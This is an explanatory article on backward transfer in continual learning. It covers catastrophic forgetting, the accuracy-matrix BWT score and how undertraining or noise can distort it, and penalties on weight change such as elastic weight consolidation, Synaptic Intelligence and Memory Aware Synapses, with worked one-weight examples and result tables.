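# Backward transfer in sequential learning: penalising weight change versus allowing updates that improve earlier tasks

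## Learning tasks in sequence, and why later learning might improve earlier tasks

Sequential learning, more often called continual learning, trains one model on tasks that arrive one after another, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. The model is usually a neural network, a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training on a new task changes weights that the model also uses for earlier tasks. Researchers call the resulting change in performance on the earlier tasks backward transfer. It is usually negative, meaning that later training makes performance on those tasks worse, but it can be positive if later training improves it.

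People accept training on tasks in sequence mostly because the alternative takes so much computation. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to use that alternative, retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, consider full retraining impractical for large language models that need frequent updates, and storing old examples also raises privacy problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, say the aim is to learn contents one by one and "behave as if they were observed simultaneously".

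### What training on a new task does to an old one

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight slightly against its slope to lower the loss. Training repeats these steps until the weights are near a minimum, where the gradient is zero and no small change lowers the loss.

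Suppose a toy model has a single weight w, and its loss on task A is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −4, so a gradient step raises w, and repeated steps bring it to the minimum at w = 3, where the loss is zero. The model is then trained on task B, with loss (w + 2)², without access to the data for A. Each step from 3 towards −2 lowers the loss on B and raises the loss on A. When w reaches −2, the loss on A has risen from 0 to 25. The gradient of B's loss contains no information about A, so nothing in the procedure prevents this damage. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the damage is large.

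The toy example has only one weight, so no setting suits both tasks. Real networks have many more weights, and Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that many different weight settings give the same performance on a task. This makes it likely that some good setting for B lies close to the one already found for A. Joint training, meaning training on the data of all tasks at once, can find a setting that works for both. The same network that forgets A when B follows it can learn both when their examples alternate, so van de Ven and colleagues conclude that limited capacity does not cause the forgetting. When B is trained after A, the gradient steps lead to whichever low point of B's loss is downhill, and the weights there may perform very badly on A.

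It was not obvious at first how badly learning a new task would damage a network's performance on old ones. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and the same sums reversed) and then on the "twos". Learning the twos wiped out the ones, and none of the changes they tried in the set-up prevented this. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale with a different kind of model and got the same result, with error on the ones table rising from 0% to 100% after training on the twos.

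### Three settings, and what the output layer has to do with it

How much an earlier task can lose or gain depends heavily on what the network must predict at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and tests each on the same data. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits, and Split CIFAR-100 divides photographs of 100 kinds of object into ten tasks of ten kinds. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over all tasks, for plain sequential training and for joint training.

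| Setting | Question at test time, for digits | Output layer | Split MNIST, sequential / joint | Split CIFAR-100, sequential / joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task identity given (task-incremental) | This is a 0 or a 1: which? | Separate for each task | 84.3% / 99.7% | 61.4% / 78.8% |
| Same labels, changing inputs (domain-incremental) | Even or odd, from any pair? | Shared by all tasks | 60.1% / 98.6% | 18.4% / 46.9% |
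| New classes added to one classifier (class-incremental) | Which of the ten digits? | Shared, one unit per class | 19.9% / 98.2% | 7.7% / 49.8% |

The 19.9% in the bottom row is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits it had learned.

The output layer is the final set of weights, which turns the network's internal features (quantities it computes from the input, such as the presence of a loop or a vertical stroke) into a score for each possible answer. When every task has its own output layer, training on B doesn't change A's, so B can help or harm A only through the shared layers underneath. This protects A but also limits what it can gain, because A's output weights fit the features as they were at the end of A's training and don't change even if B's training produces better features. One response is to adjust those weights later. *Continual Learning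 of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) does this, updating only the output-layer weights of earlier tasks that resemble the new one.

The most extreme form of separation gives each task its own network, which makes both forgetting and backward transfer impossible. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, for agents that learn by trial and reward, methods that store each task's parameters cannot improve an earlier task afterwards. Only two of the methods it compares could improve earlier tasks even in theory, and both forgot a good deal instead.

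Separate networks are still a useful baseline, because beating them requires some positive transfer, forward or backward. On Split CIFAR-100 with task identity given, van de Ven and colleagues measured 76.8% accuracy for separate networks and 78.8% for joint training. Only two of the eight other sequential methods they tried in that setting did better than separate networks. On Split MNIST, the gap between separate networks and joint training was 0.1 percentage points. These small gaps leave very little room to observe backward transfer on these benchmarks. They are partly an artefact of the set-up, because every method on Split CIFAR-100 used feature layers that had already been trained on a similar set of photographs and then held fixed. Much of what could have transferred between tasks had therefore been learned before the first task began.

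Adding new classes to one classifier also makes the earlier classes harder to identify. The network must distinguish ten classes after the first CIFAR-100 task and a hundred after the last. Joint training reached 78.8% when the network was told which group of ten an image came from and 49.8% when it was not. So even a learner that had forgotten nothing would probably score lower on the first ten classes, because it would have ninety more classes to choose from. Measured backward transfer is positive only if later learning improves performance on the earlier classes by more than this drop.

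The most favourable case is probably when the labels stay the same and the inputs change. B's examples then train the same output weights that A uses, so they can help A more but also harm it more. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied an industrial example, using maintenance data from Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in use, and the machines generated too much data to keep it all. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain sequential training and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that the setting matters in practice, though the stated goal was to preserve performance on the older configurations, not to improve it.

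### Why later learning might help

Suppose someone learns to drive during two dry weeks in July and then drives through a snowy winter. On ice they learn to brake early, keep their distance and notice when the tyres are losing grip. By spring they may well be better at driving on dry roads than they were in July, without having practised on them since. This improvement is possible because the short summer course left them with more to learn and because the two kinds of driving share skills. If they had spent the winter in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, some of their new habits would have made them worse drivers at home.

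If training on A had reached a minimum of A's loss, no small step made to learn B could lower that loss. Training on B could still improve performance on A in two cases. First, training on A may have been too short, stopping while the loss was still falling. Second, A may have had so few examples that a low loss on them poorly predicted performance on new ones. B's data can then correct errors the model learned from A's data, even if the loss on A's training examples rises slightly.

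Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025) show the effect of stopping early quite clearly in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on neuroscience tasks such as remembering the direction of a stimulus and then responding towards it or away from it. The tasks are built from shared phases (fixate, watch, remember, respond), and each phase has its own set of weights, which every task containing that phase reuses. When they switched tasks before the network had become proficient, the loss on the earlier task kept falling during training on the next one, if the two shared phases. In the same experiment, a method that confines weight updates to directions the earlier tasks had not used gave no such gain.

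*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) provides a second case. It defined backward transfer as a score, roughly accuracy on earlier tasks at the end of training minus accuracy just after learning each one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested their method on twenty tasks, each showing handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, with only 1,000 examples per task. With one pass through each task's data, the method scored +0.05, an average gain of five percentage points on earlier tasks. The score fell to +0.02 with two passes and −0.02 with five, while final accuracy rose from 86% with one pass to 89% with five. Much of the gain at one pass therefore seems to come from later tasks making up for incomplete training on earlier ones. This helps when the data can be seen only once, but when five passes are possible, the five-pass model is the better choice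 because its final accuracy is higher despite slight forgetting.

The same experiment offers some support for the idea that related tasks help each other. One network trained on the shuffled data of all twenty rotations reached 83% after a single pass, against 56% for twenty independent networks. After five passes, the joint network reached 89% and the independent networks 67%. But the independent networks were also much smaller, with five hidden units per layer against the joint network's hundred, and networks that small would struggle with digits in any case. Sharing data across rotations surely helps, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

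Later tasks may also improve performance on A by teaching something that training on A did not. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, returned to the ones and twos with a very different network. Its sixteen parameters were arranged so that the right values would implement the rule for adding binary numbers, including carrying. The network trained for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and the loss on the ones kept falling throughout. Every sum is evidence about the same rule, so practice on 7 + 2 also improves 7 + 1. Two of the sixteen parameters never settled, because no sum in either table requires adding 1 and 1 with a 1 already carried. It is fair to object that Ruiz-Garcia built the answer into the architecture, and that the two tasks are really one task split in half. But the training order was the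 same as in 1989, so the experiment still shows that forgetting the ones results from how a network represents addition.

Learning a related task does not guarantee improvement on an earlier one. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) studies models that keep a small learned add-on, called a prompt, for each task. Letting the new task's gradients update an earlier task's prompt freely did not improve the earlier task, even when the two tasks were related, because the updates could still overwrite directions that the earlier task depended on. A method intended to produce backward transfer therefore needs a way to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

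### Distance moved or damage done

Some methods for preventing forgetting penalise changes to the weights, while others restrict increases in the loss on earlier tasks. The best-known example of the first kind is elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who developed it, compare its penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that mattered most. Gradient Episodic Memory, developed by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is an example of the second kind. It keeps some old examples and blocks only the updates that would raise the loss on them, so it allows updates that lower the loss. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Not-Forgetting* that minimising change to the old model "inevitably limits" backward transfer, because it treats every update for the new task as interference, even though some would improve performance on the old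 task.

In the one-weight model, suppose training on A stopped early, at w = 1, with A's best value still at 3, and suppose B's best value is 5. Moving the weight from 1 to 3 lowers the loss on A from 4 to 0, and moving it from 3 to 5 raises the loss back to 4. Plain training on B would therefore move the weight four units and leave the loss on A unchanged. A rule that blocks only damage to A would let the weight move freely to 3 and stop it there. A penalty on distance from 1 resists movement from the first step, even while A is improving, but the weight can still move part of the way towards 5, and A can still improve as a result.

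## How backward transfer is measured and what can distort the score

Researchers find out whether an earlier task has improved by testing the model on it again after later training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set out the standard procedure. Each time the model finishes one of its T tasks, they measure its accuracy on all T of them, using test examples kept out of training. The results fill a square table, the accuracy matrix R, in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row and describes the final model. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds each task's score just after its own training:

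BWT = [ (R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

The sum stops at task T − 1 because no training follows the last task. Suppose a model learns three tasks with the accuracies below, in per cent. The example omits the entries above the diagonal, which are used to measure forward transfer.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 70 | | |
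| After training on task 2 | 74 | 80 | |
| After training on task 3 | 72 | 78 | 81 |

Average accuracy is 77. Task 1 ends two points above its first score and task 2 ends two points below, so BWT is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0. The score is zero because later training helped task 1 as much as it harmed task 2, and the two changes cancel in the average.

If task 1 had first scored 75 instead of 70 and the final model were exactly the same, the task's contribution would change from +2 to −3, and BWT would fall from 0 to −2.5. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the final model. A method can get a higher BWT by finishing higher or by starting lower, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) interprets a positive value as a sign that later learning improved the model's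 internal features, which is a little more than the score alone supports.

### Variants of the score

Many papers also report forgetting, which measures each task's fall from its best earlier score. In the example, task 1 peaked at 74 and ended at 72, and task 2 fell from 80 to 78, so forgetting is two points although BWT is zero. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that forgetting can never be smaller than BWT with its sign reversed, because a task's best score is at least as high as its first. The gap between these two numbers is also useful, because it equals the average amount by which tasks' best earlier scores exceeded their first scores.

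Another variant, from *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018), averages the changes after every task instead of only at the end, which in the example gives (4 + 2 − 2) / 3, or about 1.3 points. It then splits this average into two scores. Positive backward transfer, BWT+, equals the average if that is above zero, and zero otherwise. "Remembering" is 1 minus the size of any negative average. The example model gets a perfect 1 for remembering even though task 2 lost two points, because the split applies to the average and not to each task.

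This happens in practice. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026) use these scores in *FreeMOCA* to compare methods for recognising families of malicious software. On their Android data, one method, CLeWI, scores 1.0000 for remembering and 0.0589 for forgetting. Their stated formula for forgetting would give zero here, so they probably computed that number from each task's best score. Either way, CLeWI had lost about six points somewhere despite its perfect score for remembering.

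Some papers use a different baseline. *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning* (2025) compares later accuracy on a task with that of a separate model trained from scratch on that task alone. This guards against a baseline that is low because the sequential method learned the task badly. But the score then also includes forward transfer, meaning any head start the task got from earlier tasks, so a positive score no longer shows that later learning helped.

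Papers differ on whether a higher score is better. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which is BWT with the sign reversed, so lower is better. When new classes keep arriving, the score also depends on which classes the model may choose from at test time. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) restricts the model to the earlier task's classes when computing BWT, but lets it choose among all classes so far when computing forgetting. It notes that the forgetting measure does not adjust for the task getting harder as classes accumulate.

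### Low first scores

Undertraining is the most obvious cause of a low baseline, and it probably explains why Gradient Episodic Memory's BWT was positive after one pass through each task's data and slightly negative after five.

A method can also score well because it barely learns new tasks and so has little to forget. In the table, the Split MNIST rows come from Smith and colleagues (2026). The other rows come from *MANGO* (Awasthi, Apolinario and Roy, 2026), where the model goes through the data only once.

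| Benchmark | Method | Final accuracy | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, new classes added | LwF | 24.2% | +0.1 |
| | Plain sequential training | 19.7% | −79.5 |
| | 4MAS | 98.3% | −1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes added | ER-ACE | 11.8% | +0.5 |
| | MANGO | 19.7% | −38.2 |
| CLEAR-10, same classes, changing photographs | Plain replay | 65.2% | −10.0 |
| | MANGO | 66.9% | +15.1 |

LwF (Learning without Forgetting) is a distillation method that trains the network to keep producing its old outputs on the new task's inputs. It had the best BWT on all three of Smith and colleagues' benchmarks, but its final accuracy was never above 24.2%. On Split MNIST, its accuracy was only a few points better than that of plain sequential training, whose BWT was almost 80 points worse. Plain training learned each pair of digits and then forgot it, while LwF never learned most of the pairs. Smith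 and colleagues' own method, 4MAS, which replays stored and generated examples, had a slightly negative BWT but got nearly every digit right.

The pattern was similar on Split CIFAR-100, where LwF reached 10.8% accuracy with a BWT of −3.9 and 4MAS reached 29.3% with a BWT of −25.8. It is uncertain how weak LwF is on that benchmark, because Smith and colleagues could not reproduce a previously reported accuracy of 25.6% with the same code. But they rightly conclude from their own runs that BWT alone does not indicate successful continual learning.

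ER-ACE is a replay method that computes the loss separately for new and stored examples. Awasthi and colleagues found that its BWT on CIFAR-100 was near zero, almost 39 points better than that of their own method, MANGO, but its accuracy was eight points lower than MANGO's. ER-ACE still had the third-best accuracy of the nine methods they compared, and it beat plain replay, which reached 9.3%. The comparison shows that BWT is a poor guide to accuracy. MANGO ranked first by accuracy and seventh by BWT, while another replay method, iCaRL, ranked last by accuracy and second by BWT.

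Awasthi and colleagues argue for this reason that BWT is less informative when the model sees the data once, since cautious updates can bring it close to zero. The same caution applies to their BWT of +15.1 on CLEAR-10, which they present as evidence that MANGO learns features that generalise. MANGO and plain replay finished less than two points apart in accuracy but 25 points apart in BWT, so most of the BWT gap must come from their first scores. Plain replay did well on each new set of photographs and then lost some of what it had learned, whereas MANGO started lower and caught up. MANGO may have started lower because it multiplies every gradient by a number between 0 and 1, which slows learning when the model sees the data only once. MANGO had the best final accuracy, but only by four points over plain sequential training, so the practical benefit was much smaller than fifteen points.

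*FreeMOCA* may have a similar problem. It reports a BWT of +0.148 on Android malware. After each task, the method averages the new weights with the old ones, layer by layer. If the first scores come from the averaged model, the averaging could lower this baseline, because it pulls the model back towards weights from before the new malware families appeared. Later tasks might then restore some of what the averaging removed. The same method scored −0.006 on Windows malware, so the large gain on Android did not come from a general property of the method.

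### Zeros, averages and noise

Separate networks cannot affect one another, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's independent networks had a BWT of −0.00 at every length of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that high average accuracy with near-zero BWT typically comes from such isolation. A near-zero score indicates little forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the tasks could have helped each other.

When tasks do share parameters, an average over them can hide large changes in both directions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published their full matrices, including one for plain sequential training on twenty versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. BWT was about −20 points, but the score on the first version fell from 78% to 52% over the next three tasks and then rose to 63% after the fifth. Training on the fifth task therefore improved the first, even though the two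 sets of shuffled images look nothing alike. This was a partial recovery from earlier damage, but comparing only neighbouring rows of the matrix would make it look like a substantial gain.

Small scores may also be noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so on a task with ten classes, a gain of 0.3 points means three more images classified correctly. Averaging over tasks and repeated runs helps, but often not enough. ER-ACE scored +0.5 ± 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and a method called LODE scored +0.5 ± 6.5 on CLEAR-10. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) describes scores of −2.6 ± 0.9 and −2.3 ± 1.4 as comparable, which is reasonable given the uncertainties.

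*Turning Back Without Forgetting* contains a more direct check on the size of the noise. It tests ProgPrompt, which freezes each task's prompt after training on that task and never changes the underlying model. Its BWT should be exactly zero, but the measured values include −0.12 ± 0.31 and −0.37 ± 0.26. Unless part of the set-up was not fully frozen, errors of a few tenths of a point are normal in this kind of experiment.

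Scores for single pairs of tasks can be even less stable. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* reports two sets of results for updating an earlier prompt without restrictions. Four pairs of tasks appear in both sets, and the score changes sign for three of them. For example, after training on Amazon product reviews, accuracy on IMDb film reviews falls by 4.4 points in one set and rises by 1.0 in the other. The settings may have differed, but neither set has error bars, so both numbers are hard to interpret.

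### Controls that would isolate transfer

Repeating the experiment with different random seeds is the easiest control and a common one. Smith and colleagues used ten seeds, and Awasthi and colleagues used five. Varying the task order is less common but may matter more. Chen and colleagues trained one small add-on to a language model on the same fifteen tasks in two orders, with no protection against forgetting. Average performance was 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in the other. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* also uses two orders for each benchmark, and its method's BWT is positive in both, but two is a small sample of the possible orders.

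Publishing the whole matrix, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did, lets readers see which tasks gained and how high each one started. Scores for selected pairs, which Lin and colleagues report, show some of this. It also helps to know how much improvement was possible. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues retrained a network from scratch on all the data so far each time ten new CIFAR-100 classes arrived, and got a BWT+ of 0.067. Later data could add roughly seven points to earlier tasks on that benchmark, but the four sequential methods they tested all scored zero.

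If training on an unrelated later task raises the earlier task's score as much as training on a related one, the gain probably has little to do with shared knowledge. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* comes closest to testing this. With unrestricted updates, the earlier task lost an average of 5.4 points in four unrelated pairs and 5.2 in four related pairs, so relatedness made almost no difference. It mattered much more in the full method, which updates only the earlier prompts that seem related to the new task. Removing that selection step lowered BWT from +1.95 to −1.78, which is fairly good evidence that additional updating alone does not produce the gain.

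The most informative control would be equal extra training on the earlier task. In the three-task example, a copy of the model saved after task 1 would be trained further on task 1's data, for as many steps as tasks 2 and 3 took. If the copy rose from 70 to 73, the two-point gain in the original sequence could reflect unfinished training on task 1. Training on tasks 2 and 3 must have provided something that more training on task 1 did not if the copy stayed at 70.

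The main results of *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, *MANGO* and *FreeMOCA* lack this comparison. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test of one, two and five passes through the data is only a partial substitute because it lengthens training on every task at once. The gap matters especially for *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, whose method adds 34% to training time on one model and 44% on another, partly to update earlier prompts. Training on the earlier tasks' own data for that extra time might have produced the same improvement.

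## Quadratic penalties on weight change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored examples. When training on task A ends, it saves each weight's current value, called the anchor, and an importance weight that estimates how much A depends on that weight. Training on B then minimises B's loss plus a quadratic penalty, which grows with the squared distance between each weight and its anchor, scaled by the importance weight. Training on B does not use A's loss directly, so performance on A depends on how well the penalty approximates that loss.

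### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty by asking how probable each possible setting of the weights is, given the data. Write θ for all the weights together, and D_A and D_B for the data of the two tasks. B's loss is minus the log of the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct answers, so L_B(θ) = −log p(D_B | θ). If the two datasets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

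log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

Joint training maximises the left side over the weights. On the right, the first term is minus B's loss, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. All the information from A's data is in the middle term, the posterior after learning A, which serves as the prior for learning B. If we knew this posterior exactly, we could discard A's data and still train as if on both tasks.

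For a real network nobody can compute this term exactly, so EWC approximates it near the anchor. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. The derivation assumes that training on A reached a minimum, where the slope is zero. The simplest description of the surface around a minimum is a bowl, and the second derivatives (the rates at which the slopes change) determine how steep its sides are. A bowl-shaped loss corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on the anchor. There is one second derivative for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a large network. EWC keeps only the one for each weight on its own, and estimates it with a quantity called the Fisher information. Training on B then minimises

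L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

The sum runs over all the weights. θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_A,i is its anchor, and F_i is its Fisher information, which serves as the importance weight. λ, which the experimenter tunes, sets the strength of the whole penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use it in place of the number of examples in A's data, which appears in the derivation.

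In the one-weight model, A's loss was (w − 3)². Suppose training on A reaches w = 3. The second derivative of the loss there is 2, so with F = 2 and λ = 1 the penalty is (w − 3)², the same as A's loss. Training on B with this penalty is therefore the same as training on A and B jointly. The losses of real networks are not exactly quadratic, so the penalty matches A's loss only near the anchor.

Ignoring interactions between weights adds another error. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, and task A needs that sum to be 4. Starting from (2, 2), a move to (3, 1) leaves the output correct, while a move to (3, 3) makes it wrong by 2. EWC gives both moves the same penalty because it penalises each weight separately. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) used a fuller approximation that keeps some of these interactions. It reached over 90% accuracy across fifty shuffled versions of the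 MNIST digits, which they found was substantially better than related methods.

### What the Fisher information measures

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition. For a classifier it is

F_i = average over A's inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

For each input, F_i is the average squared rate at which the log probability of an answer y changes as weight i changes. The average is over all possible answers, using the probabilities that the model itself gives them. F_i is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions.

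Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity because it approximates the second derivative near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone, and is never negative. The formula does not include the correct labels, so F_i measures how sensitive the predictions are to a weight, whether or not those predictions are right.

### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Two other well-known methods use the same kind of penalty but compute the importance weights differently. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) estimates importance while training on A is still under way, by crediting each weight with its share of the fall in the loss:

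Ω_i = Σ_t (−g_i(t) Δθ_i(t)) / (D_i² + ξ)

Here g_i(t) is the slope of the loss for weight i at step t, and Δθ_i(t) is the weight's movement in that step. Their product, with the sign reversed, is roughly how much the step lowered the loss. D_i is the weight's total movement during the task, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by D_i² puts the result on the same scale as a second derivative. In the one-weight model, moving from 0 to 3 lowers A's loss by 9, so Ω is 9/3² = 1, and the penalty Ω(w − 3)² again equals A's loss.

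Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how much the size of the network's output changes when a weight changes:

Ω_i = average over inputs x of | ∂‖f(x; θ)‖ / ∂θ_i |

f(x; θ) is the list of scores that the network produces for input x, and ‖f‖ is the length of that list treated as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares). This calculation needs no labels, so it can use any suitable inputs.

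*Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, although the three measures look like different ideas. An earlier version of the work, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), notes that nobody had known how similar the measures were, and that SI and MAS had no solid theoretical explanation. The connection is fairly intuitive for MAS, which averages the absolute sizes of slopes. The Fisher information averages their squares, and the square root of an average square is usually close to proportional to an average size.

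SI's connection to the Fisher information comes from a bias. SI multiplies each training step by the slope computed from the same small batch of examples that produced the step. Chance features of the batch affect both numbers, so their product tends to be positive even when the step doesn't reduce the overall loss. The sum of these products then largely reflects how much the slopes vary between batches, which is closely related to the Fisher information. Benzing found that SI works mostly because of this bias, and not because it tracks each weight's contribution to learning, which was the original explanation.

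Taking a square root also narrows the differences between weights. If one weight has a hundred times the Fisher information of another, SI and MAS would penalise changes to it only about ten times as strongly. The three methods can therefore differ in how strongly they protect each weight, but all of them measure sensitivity.

### The same cost in both directions

If training on A stops early at w = 1, as before, A's loss around that point is exactly 4 − 4(w − 1) + (w − 1)². The middle term comes from the slope, which is negative, so raising w would lower the loss. The EWC penalty keeps only the last term. The standard reason for dropping the slope, given in Carta's lecture slides *Continual Learning Regularization Priors*, is that it should be close to zero at the end of training. When it isn't, the penalty leaves out the information needed to improve A. Moving w from 1 to 3 lowers A's loss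 from 4 to 0, and moving it from 1 to −1 raises the loss from 4 to 16, but the penalty is 4 in both cases.

Better importance weights cannot make a quadratic penalty favour one direction of change over the other. They change how steeply the penalty rises, but it is always lowest at the anchor and symmetric around it. Squaring the slopes of the loss also removes their signs. If two examples both have a slope of −4, raising the weight would reduce the loss on both. Slopes of −4 and +4 cancel out, yet the average square is 16 for both pairs. The exact Fisher information reveals even less about direction, because the slopes, weighted by the model's own probabilities, always average to zero before squaring.

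The penalty is flat at the anchor, so it barely affects the first small movements in either direction. Whether A improves therefore depends on which way B's loss moves the weight. Storing the slope of A's loss at the anchor would take only one more number per weight and, in this example, would recover A's loss exactly. The slope would help less after thorough training, when it is close to zero.

Stopping early can also distort the importance weights. If the weight started at 0 and training on A stopped at 1, A's loss fell by 5 over a distance of 1, so SI would compute an importance of 5 instead of the correct 1. The penalty on moving the weight would then be five times too strong in the case where A would gain most from further movement.

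### More than two tasks

When the model learns a third task, both A and B need to be protected. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, with its own anchor and importance weights. They noted that these penalties could also be combined into one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

Huszár objected that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts A's data twice. EWC penalises movement away from A's anchor while training on B, so B's anchor already reflects what the model learned from A. Suppose A's loss is w² and B's is (w − 4)². A's anchor is then 0. Training on B with the penalty minimises w² + (w − 4)², which puts B's anchor at 2. This sum equals 2(w − 2)² + 8, so the right penalty for the third task is a single quadratic centred on 2. Separate penalties of w² for A and (w − 2)² for B have their lowest sum at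 w = 1, so they would pull the model back towards A even if the third task's loss did not depend on this weight.

Huszár's alternative adds up the importance weights of all earlier tasks and keeps only the most recent anchor. This also keeps storage from growing with the number of tasks. He acknowledged that a larger λ for later tasks could partly offset the bias, so experimenters who tune λ for each task might never notice it.

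Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that the elastic weight consolidation penalty is "empirically valid". They accepted that the two versions differ from the third task onwards, but defended separate penalties because they work in practice. I think the two positions are compatible, since Huszár's argument is about what the Bayesian derivation implies, and a tuned method can work well without following it exactly. Both versions remain in use. Van de Ven and colleagues used separate penalties in their 2022 comparison of the three settings, and van de Ven's 2025 study used the single penalty.

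### The original experiments and a replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on shuffled MNIST digits. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as soon as training on the second began. A penalty applied equally to every weight preserved much of the first task but constrained the network too much to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in a row while keeping its accuracy on the earlier ones, and its error grew only modestly over longer sequences. According to the importance weights, two tasks with very different shufflings relied on different weights near the input but on many of the same weights near the output, where both had to produce the same ten labels.

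The second test used sets of ten Atari games, each scored up to 1 for human-level play. With plain training, the agent's total score never rose above 1. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, though it scored lower than ten separately trained networks would have. This was an easier test of memory than the digits test, because the agent returned to the same games several times and the network had a few weights specific to each game.

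To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game, Breakout. Noise that largely spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher information does identify weights that matter. But noise confined to weights that supposedly had no effect did just as much damage as the noise that largely spared the important ones, so EWC underestimated the importance of some weights.

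Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again forgot less than plain training and the equal penalty, but it did not reach the original accuracy. They suggest that differences in tuning, architecture or computing power, or undisclosed training tricks, could explain the gap. Over ten shuffled tasks, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task. A bias towards the first task would fit Huszár's objection to separate penalties, which Loke and colleagues used. But plain training forgot little in this experiment, so EWC had little room to do better, and they did not test the single penalty.

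Loke and colleagues first tried to follow the original stopping rule, which ends training on a task when error rises on all the tasks so far. Forgetting of earlier tasks triggered the rule so quickly that most tasks received only about two passes through their data, so the team ran the comparison again with ten passes per task.

### How these penalties perform now

Results for EWC depend partly on how the experimenter computes the Fisher information. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible answer to every example, so most researchers take shortcuts. One common shortcut is the empirical Fisher, which uses only the correct answer. Popular software libraries also combine the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Van de Ven compared five versions of the calculation on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten kinds of object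 into five tasks, with task identity given.

| How the Fisher information is computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, from all examples | 84.9% | 972 seconds |
| Exactly, from 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 seconds |
| One answer per example, drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% | 817 seconds |
| Correct answer only | 83.3% | 817 seconds |
| Correct answer only, combined over batches | 83.4% | 667 seconds |
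| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 seconds |

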